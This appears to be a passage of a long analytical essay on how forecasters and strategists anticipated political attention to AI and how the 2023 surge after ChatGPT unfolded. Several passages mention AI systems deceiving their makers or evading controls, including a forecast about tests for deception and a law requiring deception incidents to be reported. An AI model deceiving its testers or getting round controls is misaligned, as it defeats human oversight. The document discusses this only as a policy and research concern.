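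Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, answered the same questions in 2018 and graded himself in *5 Year Predictions* (2023). He gave a 60% chance that AI risk would feel more widely accepted. If it did, as seems right, his Brier score for that answer is 0.16, slightly better than Alexander's 0.25. He also gave a 60% chance that self-driving trucks would replace at least 5% of American truck drivers by 2023, while Alexander gave 10%. This didn't happen, so McCluskey scored 0.36, much worse than Alexander's 0.01. Two questions are too few to establish who is the better forecaster, but they show that a person can be too optimistic about a technology and still judge its reception fairly well.

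McCluskey also forecast a 70% chance of a recession that would push American unemployment above 6%, and he expected roughly half of the people who commented on its causes to blame technology. Unemployment rose far above 6% in 2020, but because of the coronavirus pandemic, and McCluskey wrote that he had been "very wrong about the causes". His forecast was unusual in separating job losses from the public's explanation for them, which Andrew Yang's warnings about truck drivers had not done.

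### What Metaculus asked

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and combines their answers into a community prediction. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found weak evidence that the community had expected too much progress in AI. Metaculus had 259 questions in its AI category at the time of the review.

Metaculus had at least one question about politics, which asked when the United States would pass its first law concerning AI. By 2021 it had received 422 predictions, compared with 910 for a question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI through a clause in a defence bill three years earlier, but people were still forecasting the first AI law, so such a clause apparently did not count.

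New laws are a late sign of elite attention, but the question measures that attention separately from AI capability. It also shows that forecasters were willing to predict political events involving AI when asked.

Metaculus users also estimated the likelihood of one of the supposed triggers, very fast economic growth, giving a 71% chance of a slow takeoff as Paul Christiano had defined it. Forecasters apparently did not estimate the likelihood of the alarm that Christiano expected to come with that growth.

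Metaculus also collected forecasts of public salience before ChatGPT. In September 2021, it asked whether at least 1% of Gallup respondents would name something to do with space as the country's most important problem by 2030 (*By 2030, will at least 1% of Gallup respondents report the most ...*, 2021). The 44 forecasters put the chance at 6.5%, with the middle half of their estimates between 2% and 13%. Anyone could have asked the same question about AI, but no such question from before November 2022 has come to light. By May 2023, Metaculus (2023) had a question about when concern about AI would go mainstream in the United States.

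In 2022 Metaculus also ran a tournament on 30 measures of human progress from the website Our World in Data. Forecasters predicted the value of each measure 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. Two measures were the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system and total annual investment in AI companies. Others were political, such as trust in government and the number of people living in liberal democracies, but none measured political attention to AI.

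The rules for choosing measures partly explain this. Metaculus wanted measures that were global, had regularly updated data, and made sense over both one year and a hundred. Gallup's question covers only Americans, so it would not have met the global requirement. The organisers may have thought political attention to AI was very important but lacked suitable data on it.

The best-known prediction about warning shots had a numerical counterpart on Elicit, a website where anyone could post a question. The scenario was that AI researchers learned, before AGI, of a catastrophe caused by an AI that had deceived its makers. The 35 forecasts gave about a 40% chance that the share of AI research spending devoted to alignment (making AI do what people intend) would then rise by more than half within two years. The question was about research budgets, and few people answered it, but they were forecasting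 society's response as an uncertainty separate from the event.

### Foretell's questions for policy-makers

CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, started a forecasting platform called Foretell in 2020. It had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains that officials want answers to large questions, such as whether tension between the United States and China will grow, but forecasters can be scored only on narrow ones. CSET therefore broke each large question into trends, found measures for each trend, and asked forecasters to predict the measures.

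It then compared the forecasters' answers with a projection from past data. In one example, the projection for American trade with China in 2021 was $142 billion higher than the forecasters' figure of $505 billion. The projection's confidence interval, the range in which it expected the figure to fall, was $156 billion wide. The "trend departure" was therefore

142 ÷ 156 = 0.9.

Officials can infer from a large number that forecasters expect a break with the past. CSET could have done the same with congressional hearings on AI by projecting the count from earlier years and asking whether forecasters expected many more.

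Page and colleagues listed "public interest in automation" among the trends that might shape the world of 2025, and in one of their three scenarios a booming AI industry benefits from it. But none of the 11 measures in their published results tracked that interest, although one measured public opinion on another subject, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China. They expected interest in automation to help the industry, and did not discuss whether it might lead voters to demand restrictions.

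Among Foretell's other questions, those about AI and national security came closest to politics. Forecasters' average prediction for Department of Defense spending on AI research contracts in the second half of 2020 was $441 million. The actual figure was $302.8 million, making this their largest error up to that point. They also gave a 66% chance that the United States would impose new export controls on at least one of five leading Chinese chipmakers in 2021. Both forecasts were about government action and were made separately from any forecast of AI capability.

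For one question, forecasters estimated what percentage of American news articles on AI in the second half of 2021 would also mention privacy and security. This percentage reflects what AI articles were about, but not whether the press published more of them. If the number of AI articles doubled from 100,000 one year to 200,000 the next, and the number mentioning both words doubled from 700 to 1,400, the percentage would still be 0.7% even though press attention to AI had doubled.

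In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme that makes forecasts to support US government policy, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*. Its customers were officials who already followed technology, which may be why it didn't ask forecasters when everybody else would start following technology.

### The last months before ChatGPT

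The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They forecast 59 questions about threats to humanity, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

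The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Any such estimate includes a guess about politics, since governments might act in time. One forecaster might see a 2% chance that AI will become dangerous enough to cause extinction and a 50% chance that governments will then fail to prevent it. Another might see a 20% chance of such AI but only a 5% chance that governments will fail. Both would report a 1% risk of extinction, despite disagreeing about AI and about governments.

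The organisers separated out capability by asking superforecasters how likely AI was to cause extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. The median estimate was more than four times the one given without that condition. The published AI forecasts include no equivalent question about politics, such as how likely AI would be to cause extinction if the major powers strictly regulated it by 2040.

McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, recalled that many of the others suspected the recent progress in AI was hype, like the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That would be a reason to expect transformative AI later, but not necessarily to expect politicians to ignore AI, since politicians respond to hype too.

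At about the same time, in October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird surveyed the people most likely to have thought about political timing. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, they contacted 229 people they considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. They asked what respondents' overall plan was for getting through the arrival of transformative AI, how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and what other goals they would suggest. They also asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

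*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* did not ask when governments or voters would take an interest in AI. The answer would have affected the value of many goals a funder might have, since a draft law written in 2022 is much more useful if legislators want one in 2023 than if they want one in 2040. One of the two people who ran the survey later told a reader in a comment that they had "unfortunately" done it before ChatGPT and other events opened "various policy windows". He thought new readers might notice some odd omissions, but did not name them.

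The table lists the nearest thing to a forecast of political attention in each case.

| Forecasting effort | What people forecast about AI | Nearest question to political attention |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 and 2022 | Dates of capabilities | How much priority safety research *should* have |
| Alexander and McCluskey, 2018 | Games, self-driving vehicles, job losses | Whether AI risk would feel more widely accepted by 2023 |
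| Cotra, 2020 | Date of transformative AI | None |
| Metaculus, to November 2022 | Mostly capabilities, computation and investment | Date of the first US law on AI |
| CSET's Foretell, 2020 to 2022 | Research, jobs and investment | Defence spending, export controls and topics of AI news |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Capabilities and the risk of catastrophe | None in the published AI forecasts |
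| Räuker and Aird, 2022 | Date of transformative AI and the risk of catastrophe | Which governance goals deserved funding |

### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, went further than Cotra by building a social reaction into a model of AI progress. He drafted the model before ChatGPT came out and published it in 2023. It was still a draft when he presented it that March, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

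In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long a takeoff would last, measured from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. His main quantity was *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He guessed that training AI able to do every task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20%. Developers could close that gap with, for example, 100 times as much computation and algorithms 100 times as good.

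AI itself helps to close the gap. According to the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better AI automates more tasks and so has a larger economic effect, which attracts investment in still better AI. It also speeds up research on computer hardware, which makes computation cheaper. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander gave the model's main result as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. He compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but far too steep.

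The reaction comes when the world "wakes up" to AI's economic and strategic value. Davidson placed this when AI can readily automate a few per cent of cognitive tasks, well short of the 20% at which his takeoff begins. Spending on AI grows at a moderate rate until then, after which a quickly rising share of the economy goes into training runs, chips and research, so AI reaches the later thresholds sooner.

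The wake-up resembles a forecast of when AI would gain political attention, but it depends entirely on what AI can do, so in the model a striking product can't bring it forward and a war or recession can't delay it. It is also a change in spending, and investors can invest heavily in a technology that voters hardly notice. Politicians who started paying attention to AI might even restrict it instead of funding more of it, which would slow the takeoff.

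It was reasonable for Davidson to leave such things out, because he was trying to work out how quickly AI could advance, and money and computation affect that more directly than parliamentary debates do. In his slides, he distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. How fast politicians and voters start to care about AI is a separate quantity, which he did not try to estimate.

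### One capability timeline, three chances of attention

Forecasters who expected politicians to react shortly before transformative AI arrived did not need to forecast political attention separately, because their capability timelines already implied a rough date for it. How much they missed by not forecasting it separately depends on what causes political attention.

Let C be the date of transformative AI, and let S be the date when AI reaches a chosen level of political attention, such as ten congressional hearings on AI in one month. Suppose a forecaster had the following capability timeline at the end of 2020. All the numbers in this example are invented.

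| By the end of | Chance that transformative AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% |
| 2033 | 15% |
| 2038 | 23% |

To estimate how likely AI is to become a mainstream political issue by the end of 2023, the forecaster also needs a view of how political attention is related to AI capability.

Suppose politicians start taking AI seriously only two years before transformative AI arrives. They would then do so by the end of 2023 only if transformative AI arrived by the end of 2025, which has a 3% chance. This *late model* is close to Wei Dai's 2013 prediction of a last-minute scramble. It also fits one reading of Karnofsky's expectation that people would be intensely aware of transformative AI when it was very close.

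In a *threshold model*, politicians react when AI reaches some lower level of ability, much as the world does in Davidson's model. Suppose the forecaster thinks AI will reach that level 5, 10 or 15 years before C, with each gap equally likely whatever the date of C. For S to happen by the end of 2023, C would then have to happen by the end of 2028, 2033 or 2038. The chance is the average of the three:

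(7% + 15% + 23%) ÷ 3 = 15%.

In a *news model*, politicians react to products and news stories, which can appear at any time. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a product or news story pushes AI past the chosen level of attention, however far away transformative AI is. Over the three years from 2021 to the end of 2023, the chance of S is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

With the same beliefs about the technology, a forecaster would put the chance of political attention by 2023 at 3% under the late model, 15% under the threshold model and 49% under the news model. Better research on capability would not have settled which model was right. If new evidence doubled every figure in the capability timeline, the first two chances would rise to 6% and 30%, and the third would stay at 49%.

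The news model is too simple. A product has to be fairly good before it can impress anyone, so S is never completely independent of capability. A forecaster in 2020 would also have had trouble justifying 20% a year over 5% or 40%, but could have started by counting how often a technology story had caused a burst of political attention. In March 2018, for example, newspapers reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg was answering questions in the Senate less than four weeks later, even though Facebook had not become much more capable in the meantime.

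The three models also lead to different conclusions once political attention arrives. Suppose the forecaster initially thought all three equally likely, which gives S an overall chance of about 22% by the end of 2023. If S does happen by then, the forecaster reweights each model by the chance it gave S. The news model rises from 33% to about 73%, while the threshold model falls to about 22% and the late model to about 4%. The forecaster would conclude that politicians had probably reacted to news, and would expect transformative AI only a little sooner. Someone who had considered only the late model would conclude from the same hearings that transformative AI was certain to arrive by the end of 2025.

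## November 2022 to December 2023: how far AI entered politics

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of 2023, governments had held a summit on the risks of AI, and members of Congress had proposed about twice as many AI bills that year as in 2022. More Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but hardly any named it as the country's most important problem. AI had become a mainstream issue in terms of elite attention, but not public salience.

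### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

Members of Congress first treated ChatGPT as a novelty. In late January 2023 Representative Jake Auchincloss read out a speech written by ChatGPT, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution on AI, also written by ChatGPT. In February the journalist Kevin Roose published his conversation with Microsoft's new chatbot in the *New York Times*. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

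A Tech Policy Press writer who had spent three years in Congress had seen technology journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different". Within weeks, many journalists were reporting that Congress had fallen behind on AI. The writer thought this was too simple, because Congress already had dozens of relevant proposals before it. Committees in both chambers held hearings on AI on 8 March 2023.

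OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI. On 29 March *Time* published an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt. People in the room laughed when a reporter raised the essay at a White House briefing the next day.

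On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. America First Policy Institute's *Congress Explores ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence* describes the hearing as a bipartisan attempt to understand ChatGPT and AI and work out what Congress should do. Another Senate committee held a hearing on AI in government the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023). The House planned a third for the next day. American Action Forum's *AI Trending in Congress* remarked that "Congress is as prone to fads as the rest of humanity".

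On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Governments then began to act. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a timeline of the main policy events of 2023. On 21 July, seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their systems before release, share information about risks and disclose when content came from AI. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

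The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute to study such models. On 9 December European lawmakers reached a provisional deal on the AI Act, the general law that the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

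### How much elite attention grew

The press reacted most strongly. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared articles that mentioned AI from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. Their sample was 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and the later articles gave more space to experts and political leaders and linked AI more often with danger. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

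Legislators' attention grew more slowly. Mentions of AI in the national legislatures of 80 countries rose 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Some of that increase would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Mentions grew almost tenfold from 2016 to 2023, which implies growth of about a third a year up to 2022. At that rate there would have been roughly 1,660 mentions in 2023, about 500 fewer than there were.

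These totals also depend on which countries' records the researchers search. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, from the following year's index, covers 75 countries and gives only 1,557 mentions for 2023. Comparing that figure with the earlier edition's 1,247 for 2022 would suggest a rise of just 25%.

Members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. This comparison exaggerates the growth because 2023 was the first year of a two-year Congress. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, so members introduce many bills in the first year of the next one. An earlier edition of the index counted 130 AI bills in 2021, which was also a first year. The increase from 2021 to 2023 was about 39%, compared with 106% from 2022 to 2023.

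The number of proposed state AI bills rose from 61 to 150, but this comparison has a similar problem because some state legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

The number of AI-related laws passed across 128 countries fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, and Stanford HAI judged that only two of the 28 were mainly about AI. The US Congress passed one AI-related bill in 2023. New laws lag behind attention, so a forecaster who chose in 2022 to track new laws would have recorded a decline in the same year that heads of government began meeting about AI.

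### Which harms politicians talked about

At the hearing on 16 May, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, played a recording of his cloned voice reading an introduction written by ChatGPT. He later quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own "biggest nightmare". Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

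Jobs and elections were common subjects in Congress. The timeline in Stanford HAI's AI Index includes a bill to study which occupations AI might change or replace, and another to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates. A third would have had health officials assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons or other harmful agents. None of the bills in the timeline is about people losing control of AI, but they are not a representative sample, because the index's steering committee chose them as significant.

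The executive order covered privacy, civil rights, competition and national security as well as safety. It treated bias mainly as a civil rights issue, since a biased system might unfairly reject some people's applications for jobs or housing.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI between September and December. One was about "doomsday scenarios", and the others covered subjects such as the workforce, elections, privacy and national security. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers, journalists and campaigners called for greater transparency because the public and the press could not attend.

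Several critics thought extinction was getting too much attention. The DAIR Institute, founded by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, published a reply to the pause letter asking people to focus on harms that AI was already causing. In the podcast episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, Bender and Hanna (2023) complained of an "alarmist fixation" on "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Only one forum in nine was about such dangers, which does not suggest a fixation, though a single vivid danger can dominate news coverage even when it takes up little of the agenda.

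Bender and Hanna had a stronger case when they said that laws on data privacy were overdue. Tech Policy Press also found that privacy, competition and social media had trouble getting attention in 2023 while lawmakers "started from scratch" on AI. Congress has limited time, so its focus on AI may have taken some attention away from other technology issues, including some that affect AI.

Extinction was more prominent in European politics. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. A few days before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

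### Concern

Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) gives the full results for the first three years:

| | 2021 | December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
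| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% |

Pew surveyed 11,201 adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld that the 14-point rise in concern over eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion". Most of the net change came from people who previously had mixed feelings. The December 2022 survey took place after ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot's first couple of weeks had barely affected concern.

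Greater awareness of AI does not by itself explain the rise in concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI grew by seven points, to 33%. But adults who had heard a lot were less likely to be mostly concerned than those who had heard only a little, at 31% versus 39% in December 2022. If seven in every hundred adults had moved from the second group to the first and adopted its views, overall concern would have fallen by about half a point. Instead, concern rose in both groups, to 47% and 58%, so people who already knew something about AI must have become more worried, or those who had just started to follow it were unusually worried.

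Pew's question did not distinguish between concerns about chatbots, lost privacy and extinction. In January 2023 Monmouth University polled 805 American adults by telephone and found that 55% were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. In early April YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned.

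The two pollsters used different wording and methods, so the fall from 55% to 46% does not establish a trend. Monmouth's own comparison is sounder, but its surveys were eight years apart, so the increase could have come at any time after 2015. Neither poll can show how much ChatGPT increased the fear of extinction.

Fewer people worried about their jobs. Gallup (2023) asked 491 working adults in August whether they feared that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, and 22% said yes, up from 15% in 2021. A larger share, 31%, worried about losing some of their benefits.

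### Public salience

These events had no visible effect on answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question. Gallup published monthly results for the category "Advancement of computers/technology" from September 2022 to April 2023, and its *December Wave 1* (2023) covers June to December. The category was below 0.5% in all 14 surveys. In April, the month after the pause letter, about two of the 1,013 respondents gave an answer in this category.

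Gallup's November survey began on 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened and two days after Biden signed the executive order. Nobody in the sample named technology as the most important problem. If 0.3% of Americans had thought so, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 5% chance of including none of them, so the true share was probably lower. In the same survey, 19% named the government or poor leadership and 15% named immigration.

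The jobs category can't have included many mentions of AI either, since it stayed between 1% and 3% in every 2023 survey in the two tables.

Answers to the open question can shift within weeks of a shock. In March 2023, 1% of respondents named guns or gun control. On 27 March an attacker killed six people at a school in Nashville, and in April the figure was 7%. By June it had fallen back to 2%. The war in the Middle East went from no mentions in September to 2% in November. AI's absence from the answers is therefore evidence that few people ranked it first.

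In June 2023, The Economist/YouGov (2023) asked 1,500 adults to rate 15 issues, which included guns, abortion and criminal justice reform but neither AI nor technology. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) shows that technology did not reach 1% in Gallup's open question until March and April 2024, and that by June nobody in the sample named it.

The table compares each measure before and after ChatGPT's release. Pew's "before" figure comes from shortly after the release, but it is almost the same as its 2021 figure.

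| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elite attention** | | | |
| Attention to AI on 18 news sites | June to November 2022 | December 2022 to May 2023 | Roughly tenfold |
| Mentions in 80 countries' legislatures | 1,247 in 2022 | 2,175 in 2023 | Up 74% |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 in 2022 | 181 in 2023 | Up 106% |
| AI bills proposed in US states | 61 in 2022 | 150 in 2023 | Up 146% |
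| AI laws passed in 128 countries | 39 in 2022 | 28 in 2023 | Down 28% |
| **Concern** | | | |
| Americans more concerned than excited | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023 | Up 14 points |
| **Public salience** | | | |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | Under 0.5% in autumn 2022 | Under 0.5% throughout 2023 | No measurable change |

### What caused the surge

Three possible explanations for the surge are ChatGPT, warnings from prominent scientists, and campaigns by groups worried about AI risk. Dates can rule out any that came after the surge, but they can't show how much each of the others contributed.

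Governments had begun some of their 2023 work on AI before ChatGPT came out. Stanford HAI's timeline begins on 10 January with China's rules on "deep synthesis", which covers faked images and voices. China had issued those rules in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT's release. The European Union had also been working on its AI Act for years, although in June 2023 the European Parliament added requirements for models like the one behind ChatGPT.

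In Washington, ChatGPT clearly drew attention to AI before the public warnings did. Auchincloss and Lieu used it in Congress in January 2023, and committees held their hearings on 8 March, two weeks before the pause letter and almost two months before Hinton spoke out. The warnings therefore cannot have started the surge in attention, though they may well have made it larger.

Earlier warnings also had much less effect. Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and in 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that it was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before a disaster. Both warnings made headlines, but they came before there was a popular AI product, and nothing comparable to 2023 followed.

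The effect of a popular AI product without prior warnings is untested, because the arguments about AI risk had been public for years by 2022. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, points out that DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, had also attracted attention. It calls ChatGPT's launch a "media event", meaning a carefully staged occasion that draws in the whole public. The launch did attract attention, but "carefully staged" is an odd description of something OpenAI presented as a research preview. Nobody in politics seems to have planned around the launch.

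Much of the ability behind ChatGPT existed several months before its public release. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, and software developers were already paying to use similar ones. OpenAI then trained the model further for conversation and let anyone try it for free. Politicians reacted to this public release, so a forecaster who had tracked only what AI could do would have had trouble predicting the timing.

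The effect of the scientists' warnings is harder to isolate. Hinton said that recent progress in language models had changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people. If so, the technology helped prompt his warning and influenced politicians partly through him. Ryazanov and colleagues can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the technology, because their six-month period after ChatGPT's release also includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure, Altman's hearing and the extinction statement. Pew's data can't separate them either, because Pew took no reading between December 2022 and the end of July 2023.

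Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, offer some evidence that experts led the debate in Sweden. They searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI, 31 by academics and 14 by politicians. The articles put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. The authorship figures are reasonable evidence that politicians were not leading the discussion in print, but they do not show that politicians were listening to the academics.

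Campaigners' greatest influence seems to have been on what politicians said about AI. In March 2023, people at the White House laughed at the idea that AI might kill everyone. By autumn, government leaders were raising the danger themselves. Von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement word for word, which would be hard to explain without the campaign.

Why Sunak called the Bletchley summit is less clear. He announced it on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement was published. But he had already discussed existential threats on 24 May with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all went on to sign the statement. He may have been responding to the campaigners, to the companies, or to public interest in ChatGPT.

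The companies were also lobbying in Washington. Gulf News describes private meetings and a dinner in May at which Altman entertained lawmakers by having ChatGPT write a speech for them to give in the chamber. The dinner could be evidence that either the product or the company's lobbying had influence, and its date does not show which.

In 2017, Yudkowsky predicted that a Hollywood film might set off a panic about AI. Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a villainous AI in 2023, and his deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that it had given Biden more to worry about. But the White House was already drafting the executive order on AI when the film came out in July, so the film cannot have been the original reason for it.

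Week-by-week records of what legislators and their staff read and said would be better evidence. If legislators' speeches in early 2023 often mentioned ChatGPT but rarely the pause letter, that would suggest ChatGPT was the main cause. Interviews in which committee staff said they had proposed hearings because of a scientist's warning would point to the scientists instead.

Such interviews could also show the effect of preparations made before 2022. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Those advisers were in a position to influence what Congress did once ChatGPT became popular.

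## How strategists and funders revised their views after 2023

The surge of interest in AI in 2023 surprised many people who had been planning for advanced AI. MIRI's leaders wrote that politicians and the public had listened more than they expected, and made politics their top priority. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the level of public interest had surprised his organisation. A year later, he wrote that he had not foreseen how strong the opposition would be. The researcher Matthew Barnett went further, arguing that much of the field had started from a false premise about society.

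### Barnett's argument

Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) went up on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened. His name for the premise was the assumption of an inattentive humanity. In many stories about AI, he wrote, nobody imposes substantial safety rules unless a small community of researchers steps in with some drastic act of its own. Most authors left this unstated, but Barnett saw it clearly in Marius Hobbhahn's forgotten disasters and in Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms. His case against it runs roughly as follows:

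1. In 2023 governments, scientists and the press did respond, although AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy.
2. They were reacting mainly to language models, not to a special push by effective altruists.
3. AI will go on improving visibly over years, which will give people time to study its dangers and react to them.
4. Substantial regulation will therefore probably come by default, and will get stricter as AI improves.

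The events of 2023 showed that governments would not ignore AI completely. Barnett made a good point that they had reacted to a nearly harmless technology, because real harm would give them more reason to act. But people also react to novelty, which wears off, and he had less than a year of evidence.

He was mostly right that language models came first, since members of Congress were playing with ChatGPT before the main public warnings. A reader, Ulrik Horn, objected that years of funded work might have helped, citing a ranking of think tanks that placed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute above Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, on AI. Another reader distrusted the ranking but agreed with the point, saying earlier work had made it easier for Hinton and Bengio to read up on the arguments and speak openly. If so, the events of 2023 do not show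 what governments would have done without that work.

Barnett expected the response to grow into regulation because people think ahead and often follow expert advice, AI would improve gradually enough for researchers to demonstrate what goes wrong, and people naturally care about not being killed. In April 2024, in a post collected in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he added that he could hardly name a technology that society clearly regulated too little, so campaigning for more rules would probably lead governments to regulate too much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered synthetic biology and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make germs more dangerous) as counterexamples. Neither had counted cases, so Barnett's base rate for underregulation rested on his impression.

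### A forecast about deception

Barnett also asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies he still did not expect governments to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that would hold up against an AI trying to deceive its testers. Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples included testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its internal settings (getting it "drunk", as he put it), and using a second model as a lie detector.

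He posted a matching question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Traders later gave it an 82% chance, according to the related questions listed on *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*.

Barnett's forecast has an indicator, a date and a probability, though people could argue about "sensible". Because he gave a range of probabilities, his Brier score will be between 0.01 and 0.16 if the rules appear in time, and between 0.36 and 0.81 if they do not. The forecast also depends on what the rules contain, so it could fail in a country where people talk about AI constantly but new laws cover only jobs and electricity prices. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get round their controls. This is a step towards the rules Barnett forecast, although reporting deception is easier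 than testing for it.

Barnett expected AI to be regulated anyway, so he wanted people worried about AI to focus on making the regulation good. He feared something like the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which Congress tried to stop piracy but also made it a crime to break a digital lock even for a lawful purpose. He preferred expert advice to mass campaigns. He thought governments might still miss some problems, such as the slow drift of AI systems' values over the long term.

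### Attention without adequate policy

Harrison Durland, another reader, agreed that pessimists who thought governments would do nothing useful should change their minds somewhat. He still worried that action would "get delayed, watered down, and/or diverted" to smaller risks, and that the government would then move on to the next crisis. He asked for case studies showing how often a burst of political talk leads to action. Nobody in the discussion supplied any, though they would have tested the weakest part of Barnett's argument, the step from evidence that was nearly all about attention to a conclusion about law.

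Greg Colbourn, who wanted a halt to AGI development, was worried that a moratorium was not under consideration at Bletchley. Barnett had seen no strong evidence that AI is so hard to make safe that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, while Colbourn saw no strong evidence against this. Their dispute was about how hard the technical problem is, so they could have agreed on every political forecast and still disagreed about whether the policy would be adequate.

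Sammy Martin thought events had already contradicted pessimists who expected governments to ignore AI deception until it happened. Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test whether models could deceive their human operators, though in his view nobody had yet seen an AI do this in the way researchers feared. A testing programme is weaker than a rule, however, because the institute could find a deceptive model and have no power to stop its release.

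### Why the community had underrated politics

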